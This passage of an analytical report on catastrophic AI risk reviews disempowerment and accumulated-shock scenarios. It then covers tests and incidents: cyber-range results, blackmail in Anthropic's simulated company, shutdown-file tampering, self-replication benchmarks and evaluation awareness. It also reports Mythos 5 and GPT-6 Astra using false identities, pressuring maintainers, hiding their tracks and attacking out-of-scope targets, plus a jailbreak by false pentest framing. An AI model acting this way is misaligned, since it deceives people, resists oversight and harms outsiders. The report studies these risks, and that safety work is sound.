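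The reasoning about extinction also has weaknesses. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* calls it "hardly comforting" that a single nuclear winter is unlikely to kill everyone. A commenter replies that RAND deliberately limited its study to extinction, and that a critic should begin by naming a strategy that would work. That is a reasonable challenge, but a three-person team could easily miss a method that a more capable system would find. The Sociable also quotes RAND's remark that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so examining each threat separately may understate their combined effect.

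### Institutions that no longer need people

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence without any attack or rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have a reason to keep people alive and reasonably content even when nobody demands it.

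A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages benefits from healthy, educated workers. If it raised that money from AI companies' profits instead, it would lose much less when its citizens were sick or badly taught. AI could also give the government more influence over what citizens believe, making it harder for them to organise against the government.

The argument depends on four main premises: AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly all kinds of work; organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't; institutions gradually stop serving human interests once they no longer need human labour; and people fail to stop the process because changes in the economy, politics and culture reinforce each other.

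Much of the pressure to automate would come from competition. A company can copy a trained AI system much faster than it can train another worker, and the system can work continuously. Employers must also follow minimum wage laws and safety rules and pay payroll taxes when they employ people, and few equivalents apply to AI. If young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which will give employers even more reason to automate.

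Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be well off but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed at about 60 per cent for over a century. If the economy grew tenfold while that share fell to 10 per cent, total pay would rise from 60 to 100 per cent of today's GDP. Workers would be relatively disempowered even though, if their number stayed the same, they would be richer on average. Absolute disempowerment might follow if AI companies then outbid people for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable.

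One objection is that earlier machines also destroyed many jobs, and people moved into others. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines replaced narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people the more complicated work, which AI could eventually do too. Their reply is sound if AI becomes a substitute for nearly all human thinking, but people might keep a good deal of their bargaining power if there were still some jobs that only they could do well.

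Redistribution might also break the chain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread AI use to job losses and then to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that managing this risk would largely mean integrating AI carefully and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a state which doesn't depend on its citizens has less reason to pay them.

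The evidence on that point is mixed. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, but pensioners vote, and younger workers expect to become pensioners. Oil-funded states are perhaps a closer comparison. Many are autocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state stops depending on taxpayers, particularly if they were in place beforehand. It doesn't show that they could survive if the state also stopped depending on workers, soldiers and officials.

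### Smaller shocks that add up

Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused by one overwhelming event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative version, AI contributes to many lesser problems that weaken societies until a trigger causes a collapse from which they can't recover. This doesn't require any single AI system to be exceptionally powerful, but each problem must make the others harder to fix, and the problems must arise faster than people can repair the damage.

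Crises of the same size can overwhelm a country if they come too close together. Suppose each one uses up 10 units of the country's reserves of money, equipment and public trust, and the country rebuilds 2 units a year. If a crisis comes every five years, the country recovers fully each time. If one comes every four years, it rebuilds only 8 units between crises, so its reserves shrink by 2 units each time until it can't absorb another.

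Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has weakened democracy, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

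The example fits the theory poorly in one respect, because a simultaneous attack on three continents' grids is an enormous shock that could badly damage even healthy societies. A more convincing example would start with a fairly ordinary blackout, and the usual protections against infrastructure failure would also have to fail in many places at once.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread worldwide, but weaker evidence that such shocks could become irreversible, because trade and production recovered.

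*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a problem for the accumulated shocks scenario because advanced AI needs reliable electricity, international trade and a very complicated chip supply chain, all of which would suffer if societies were breaking down. The breakdown might therefore slow the technology causing it. Existing AI systems could still continue to cause harm, however, and gradual disempowerment largely avoids the problem because the economy may look prosperous throughout.

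### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the picture of AI behind many of these scenarios. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which people still regard as ordinary technologies even though they transformed societies. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, making useful products, and spreading those products through society. High test scores don't show that a product is useful. A model can improve in months, but a hospital or power company may take years to change how it works.

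If this is right, people will have time to notice failures and correct them. A company would be unlikely to put an AI system in charge of anything important before it had proved reliable in smaller jobs, and a system that pursued one goal regardless of the consequences would probably have failed those jobs. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported slow adoption of AI in critical financial functions, which supports this view.

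*AI is not normal technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI resembles earlier technologies. AI's effects could be gradual at first and then speed up. Carlsmith's argument raises a different problem. A system with unintended goals might behave well in small jobs, and for years afterwards, because people would correct it if it didn't. A good record would then be weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a turbine, which can't change its behaviour when it is being inspected.

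Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against a sudden takeover in the near future. It is weaker against deliberate mass harm, because a terrorist can misuse a technology before hospitals and power companies adopt it. It also shows that people may have decades to respond to gradual disempowerment. But Kulveit and colleagues expect that problem to develop through slow adoption, with each step looking sensible to the organisation that takes it.

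### What would show up early

Each scenario predicts some changes that people could observe well before a catastrophe, though all of these signs have other possible explanations.

| Scenario | Early signs | Why they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Models deceive developers, escape from test environments or take resources without permission | Fewer cases could mean safer models or better concealment |
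| Deliberate mass harm | AI helps people with little training through the practical steps of making a weapon; police uncover plots that relied on it | Ability doesn't imply intent, and secret programmes may leave no public trace |
| Gradual disempowerment | Labour's share of income keeps falling, governments rely more on taxing AI profits, and organisations drop human review | Trade, tax law and weaker unions can also reduce labour's share |
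| Accumulated shocks | Failures spread further, and recovery from similar crises takes longer | Nobody knows how much damage would make recovery impossible |

Carlsmith used the term "warning shots" for early misbehaviour such as lying to people, breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources. The 2026 intrusions by models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description. Carlsmith thought it better for such warnings to come early, when systems are easier to control, but doubted they would be enough. Developers might correct the behaviour they could see without changing the goal behind it. For instance, punishing a model whenever they catch it lying could teach it to tell only lies they won't detect.

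More capable systems would also be better at predicting which behaviour people would detect. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), one precondition of the argument is that some AI systems can distinguish training from use. Growing evaluation awareness would therefore be an early sign, and would make a fall in warning shots harder to interpret.

RAND has produced an index of AI tools that could enable deliberate mass harm with biological weapons. The index can track which tools are becoming more dangerous, but more important evidence would come from experiments that use harmless substitutes for pathogens to test whether AI helps untrained people with practical laboratory work.

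Labour's share of income is the easiest of these signs to follow because statisticians already publish it. A long fall well below 60 per cent in the United States would be consistent with gradual disempowerment, especially if the tax system also came to depend less on workers. A stable share would be evidence that the process was not far advanced, although people could still be losing influence over decisions.

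Accumulated shocks are harder to monitor. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that spread between banks. But she leaves open how to set the critical thresholds and which signals would show that a society was approaching one. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) begin to address the measurement problem in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, which derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Researchers could test such indicators on past financial crises and blackouts, where they already know which systems recovered and how long it took.

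## Controlled tests of AI attack skill and obedience

Researchers can look for early signs of dangerous AI before those signs appear outside the laboratory, by giving a model a task and recording what it does. Some tests measure whether a model can carry out an attack when asked. Others measure whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would help it finish a task. The ability to attack is enough to raise concern about infrastructure, because a human attacker can supply the intention. Loss of control requires both the ability and a tendency to disobey.

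### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a set of virtual machines that simulates a company's laptops, servers and user accounts. Evaluators connect a model to one machine, give it standard security tools and a goal, such as retrieving a protected file, and leave it to work alone. The model issues a command, reads the result and chooses its next command, often thousands of times. Software records how far it gets, so even a failed attempt produces a partial score.

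Evaluators also set a budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A bigger budget allows longer reasoning and more chances to recover from mistakes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed range results. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates data theft from a company's protected database. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

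AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The longer trend is more convincing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026), which describes the ranges, reports results for seven models given the same budget of 10 million tokens. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

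### The range with industrial equipment

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to power and water systems because it simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The best models that Folkerts and colleagues tested completed fewer than two of its seven steps on average.

Mythos Preview also failed Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI warned that the failure was weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May, the first time any model had done so, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

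This is the range result that bears most directly on infrastructure. In January the attacker in Monterrey, also using a Claude model, failed to get beyond the office network. Four months later a model could sometimes complete the whole route in a simulation. But nobody was defending the simulated plant, and a simulation of the computers can't establish whether a mechanical valve or an alert technician would have prevented physical damage at a real plant.

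### Zero Energy

Both of those ranges contain weaknesses that their designers planted for the model to find. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted attack route. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. To succeed, a model had to gain administrative control of the research computers.

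Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved AISI's hardest cybersecurity simulation. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would do so. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers three OpenAI models with their misuse safeguards disabled. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of attempts.

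| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
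| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short.

Runs also became faster and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An attacker with a few thousand dollars could afford many attempts at those prices.

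How the models succeeded may matter more than the score. They formed hypotheses about how the network's defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. Utilities' software updates mostly fix known weaknesses, and a model that can do original security research is harder to stop that way.

### What the ranges leave out

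The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had software that automatically blocked suspicious activity on each computer, but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and stop it. A real team would have a long time to respond to a 15-hour run.

AISI also turned off a Windows security feature because it worked badly inside the simulation. A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems that they were supposed to reach on their own, although they still had no login details. The test therefore covers what happens after an intruder gets in, and provides much less evidence about how one gets in.

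Other simplifications could have made the attack harder. Zero Energy has no careless employees and none of the forgotten old equipment found in real networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

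Evidence on evasion is limited. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by a security company, reports that Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, although scores for finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85 to 100 per cent. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it, which contributed to the company's conclusion that Astra met its "critical" threshold for cyber risk. The two evaluations used different targets, so both results can be correct.

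The range results apply better to small utilities than to a large power company whose staff monitor its network around the clock.

### How fast attack skill is growing

AISI estimates the rate of progress from a separate set of shorter tasks, in each of which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model would complete 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

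In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024. If a horizon H doubles every d months, its length after t months is

H × 2^(t/d)

A figure of 16 minutes grows to about 45 minutes in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months. Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in the result within a few years, so the estimate's weaknesses matter.

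AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and these have the fewest human timings. The pre-Mythos estimate is fairly stable, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that the tasks were too easy to measure them properly. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and it says the curve is not a forecast.

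AISI limits each of these tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, but its range tests allow up to 100 million, and performance was still improving at that limit. The time horizons therefore understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could get from the same model.

Some people thought the alarm over Mythos Preview was excessive, partly because GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. The similar scores are a reason not to treat Anthropic's model as unique, but they make the general trend more worrying, because two competing companies reached the same level within weeks.

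### Anthropic's simulated company

In June 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues published Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known test of whether AI models are inclined to do harm. They placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company as email assistants with harmless business goals. In one scenario, the assistant read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The researchers tested whether it would threaten to expose him.

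They ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate, but not to zero.

These percentages come from one artificial situation in which the researchers had blocked most of the harmless options. They do not measure how often an AI office assistant would blackmail somebody, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. The result does show that ordinary safety training does not reliably prevent this sort of behaviour.

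In May 2026 Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the test. This is progress, but the scenario had been public for almost a year, and developers can train a model to behave well in a known scenario. Two months later, in a different test, another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, invented people online to deceive a software developer, so the earlier good results had not reliably predicted behaviour in the new test.

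### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, ran the shutdown experiments that attracted the most attention. It gave models a series of simple maths problems, then warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. The models could prevent this by altering the file that carried out the shutdown.

In 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown 79 times. When it was also instructed to allow the shutdown, it interfered 7 times. Schlatter and colleagues tested more models and versions of the instructions in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), and found that some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of runs under certain conditions.

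Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, offered a less alarming explanation. The models had been told to finish the problems and also notified about the shutdown, and the instructions may not have made clear which took priority. When the researchers stated plainly that the shutdown came first, the models they tested complied.

Their explanation accounts well for the drop from 79 to 7, but less well for the remaining 7 or for Palisade's later finding that some models still interfered under explicit instructions. Even so, the models seem to have been trying to finish the maths problems, and neither the results nor Carlsmith's argument requires them to have a wish to survive.

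The danger is slight for now, because preventing engineers from cutting off the power would be far harder than changing a file on a computer that the researchers had handed over.

### Copying itself

A model that could copy itself to other computers and pay for them would be much harder to switch off. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills this would take. The tests cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), renting computers, raising money and keeping the copies running.

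The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This sounds higher than it is, because the score counts a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p in a single attempt, the probability of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10

A model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time would therefore score about 52 per cent. This may be the right measure for a program trying to spread, which could fail nine times and still end up with a copy, but not if a single failure alerted someone.

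AISI concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. They could rent computing power and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. By December 2025 the best models were passing about 60 per cent of AISI's replication tests, up from 5 per cent in 2023. AISI had seen such abilities only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

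### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, could distort any of the obedience results. Needham and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by asking models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Given one randomly chosen example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a group of humans and 50 per cent for guessing.

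An agent can also gather clues for itself. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out part of the timeline of AISI's research.

Anthropic's blackmail study suggests how much a model's behaviour could depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. In a version where Claude Opus 4 could state whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs it classed as real and 6.5 per cent of those it classed as tests. If it had classed half the runs as tests, the overall rate would have been about 31 per cent, which doesn't describe its behaviour in either situation. A developer might then reduce the measured rate simply by making its tests easier to spot.

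However, a model that thinks it is in a simulation may also do things it would refuse to do to real people, as a person might in a video game. In the evaluations from which Claude models entered other organisations' systems, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false. Believing that nothing is real could therefore make a model look better in a test than it is, and could also lead it to cause real damage outside the test.

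### Live internet access: 122 runs in July 2026

AISI got its most important obedience result by accident in July 2026, while comparing a new cyber range with an older one in 122 runs across seven models. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block attempts to use a model for hacking.

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. They found that in 10 of the 122 runs an agent had gone outside the exercise and acted against real people or organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

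In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to pressure one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

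The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, so the incident falls well short of loss of control. But AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been among Mythos 5's 43, or about 21 per cent. That figure is not a reliable rate because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort, and agents in later runs were building on what an earlier one had left. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere.

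AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet against outsiders. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. Neither fault explains every case, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

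Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The comparison fits because a genie grants the wish as worded and ignores what the wisher assumed it would understand. Mythos 5 showed no hostility toward the maintainer, who was simply an obstacle to getting the answer.

### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

AISI then used what it had learned to design a test of whether models would attack software outside their assigned task. This time it ran the test in a simulation with no connection to the real internet. It gave GPT-6 Astra and two earlier OpenAI models a hacking task, again with the cyber classifiers off. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

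Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. If AISI gave Astra and Sol the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Astra's methods, which included false identities and comments disputing accurate security reviews, resembled those Mythos 5 used in July.

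Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that relies on agents to ask before doing something risky should therefore make sure a person answers. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

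OpenAI's own evidence suggests the opposite. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for claiming better behaviour in its launch announcement while leaving out the independent findings, which appeared only in the longer technical document. The criticism is fair, although Socket sells protection against this type of attack.

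Both results could be accurate. Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday programming but worse when it has a hard hacking task and has run out of permitted options. An average over thousands of routine jobs would hide that difference. The hard cases matter more for loss of control because they give a capable agent the most reason to break its limits.

The Astra result also matters for infrastructure. Many companies build their products on the same open-source software, so a successful attack on one project could put the same flaw into equipment at hundreds of utilities. This common-mode failure could happen even if no human attacker had chosen a target.

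### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Critics object that researchers build these situations to produce bad behaviour. The executive's affair and his plan to replace the assistant both appear in the same small set of emails. The shutdown test gives the model a way to prevent the shutdown. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario until a model misbehaves, the final percentage partly depends on how long they kept trying.

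The objection is right that 96 per cent and 29.2 per cent are not forecasts of how models will behave in an office. But the tests can still show whether and how a model can fail, just as engineers test bridges with loads they hope never to see to learn whether and how the structure can fail. One good counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that a model will never deceive people to finish a task.

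It is also much weaker against the July runs, because AISI did not design them to tempt the models into deceiving strangers, and the strangers were real. Less dramatic rule-breaking is common too. In the same month, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Artificial tests can miss the worst behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic had begun using the model internally, under monitoring. Tests before release had been too short, and their settings too simple, to bring it out.

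The best reason to doubt these results is still that a model may recognise that it is being tested. AISI names this as the main limitation of the Astra study, and its analysis of what Mythos 5 understood in July gave mixed results. More transcripts from real use would help, because the model is not being tested in them.

### Do results without safeguards count?

AISI disabled safeguards in the Zero Energy, July and Astra tests. The released models would normally refuse the same requests from a member of the public, so the tests overstate what an ordinary user can do today.

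These tests are a better guide to what determined attackers could do. By December 2025, AISI had got round the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the time this took had risen from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. Attackers can also run open-weight models without the developer's filters. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. If the recent gap persists, a skill that AISI measures in a closed model with the filters off will be available in an open-weight model about half a year later.

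On inclination, the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the filters. A cyber classifier detects and blocks attacks, so switching it off removes an obstacle but doesn't tell the model to attack anyone. The model itself decided to invent false identities in pursuit of its task. AISI did rely on the models' own training to keep them within bounds, and in most runs this worked.

Filters can still prevent the damage, and AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block what Astra did. It adds that isolation and monitoring may also be necessary, but both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. Developers sometimes run their newest models internally with fewer filters than the public versions have, so the conditions of these tests exist outside AISI.

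### How far the tests are from loss of control

No test has yet combined all the abilities that loss of control would require. In separate experiments, models have broken into a simulated company, completed parts of self-replication, interfered with a shutdown file and tried to deceive people. Researchers watched most of these experiments, and in each one the model started with computer access, money or tools that a runaway system would have to get for itself.

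The simplest missing test would measure recovery. Researchers could let an agent spread across a large simulated network, then measure how long a competent team takes to find and remove every copy. They could repeat the test with each new generation of models, much as AISI repeats its attack ranges. A rise in recovery time from an hour to a week would be stronger evidence about loss of control than another rise in the number of steps a model completes. The test would also help a water company, which has to remove an intruder from its network whether or not a person sent it.

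## Recorded incidents

Records of incidents are the best evidence of what AI has already done to real systems, because incidents are unplanned, whereas researchers choose the conditions of a test. The records are messier than test results, since journalists, companies and officials write most of them soon after the event, often before anyone has worked out what AI contributed. The organisation that knows most about an incident may also have the most to lose from disclosing it.

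### What the OECD monitor counts

According to the World Internet Conference, the OECD monitor had about 2,700 records for 2024, 4,600 for 2025 and over 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. That is roughly 225, 383 and 575 records a month, an increase of about 70 per cent from 2024 to 2025 and about 50 per cent from 2025 to 2026.

The figures from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* measure news coverage. Its software groups reports that seem to describe the same event and labels each group as an incident or a hazard. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the total includes events that harmed no one.

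The number of records R depends on two quantities:

R = N × c

N is the number of events that happened, and c is the share of them that reached the news and then the monitor. If 10,000 events happened each year and c rose from 27 to 46 per cent, the monitor's count would rise from 2,700 to 4,600 with no increase in events. Nobody knows c, but it may well have risen along with interest in AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which is consistent with the press writing more about AI in general.

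Even a perfect count of harmful events would not show whether AI had become more dangerous to use. If harmful events rose by 70 per cent while use of AI doubled, the number of events per use would fall by 15 per cent. A government worried about total harm would still care about the rise in events, but a water company deciding whether to install an AI system would want to know the rate per use.

The entries also differ in how many incidents they cover. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry from August 2026, covers more than 300. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, had collected reports from July of AI systems escaping their users' control, lying, ignoring instructions or acting harmfully, and found nearly twice as many as in June. The monitor files these incidents as one entry, as it would a single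 fake video, and some of them may also have their own entries.

The AI Incident Database counts far fewer incidents than the OECD monitor. It added incidents 1153 to 1253 between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*). That is 101 incidents, or about 34 a month, when the OECD monitor was averaging 383. Some of the 101 had happened earlier and only then come to light. Both projects are serious attempts to record the same subject, so the elevenfold gap shows how much the totals depend on the rules for counting.

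The monitor is more useful for following topics than for measuring danger. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's records into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. But a theme's share can fall because newspapers have lost interest in it. For infrastructure, a few well-investigated cases are more useful than the total number of records, provided someone has established what AI did in each case.

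### People who attacked with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying operation in which AI did most of the work. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company's report, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them.

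The attackers told Claude it was working for a security company testing its clients' defences, and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

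That percentage is hard to interpret because a large share of the activity is not necessarily a large share of the skill. Choosing a target takes one decision, while scanning its network takes thousands of commands. Claude also falsely claimed to have working login details and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic investigated its own product and is the main public source on the incident. It closed the accounts, told the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but several security researchers criticised it for publishing none of the technical traces that would let outsiders look for the same intruders. The basic claim is still believable, since a company gains little from admitting that spies found its product useful. Anthropic described theft of information but did not report tampering with industrial equipment, although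 chemical companies were among the targets.

The clearest documented use of AI against a utility is the January 2026 intrusion at the Monterrey water utility, which did not get past the office network.

Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026) quotes two commentators who cite an FBI report of 13 November about later intrusions that used an AI-powered framework called ARTEX. Some of these reportedly gained privileged access, the kind an administrator has, in under three hours, which leaves little time to respond. However, skilled people can also break in within hours.

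The same newspaper article shows how easily coverage of AI-enabled attacks can include other attacks. It describes an attack on the French bank BRED on 1 December. The bank shut down its online services and began restoring them on 3 December. The article gives no evidence that the attackers used AI. It also mentions a 2023 Australian case that did not require a frontier model, in which 1,598 bank accounts shared the password 123456 and intruders got into about 257 of them.

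### The attack on Poland's energy system

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Poland's incident-response team, CERT Polska, described the attack a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026).

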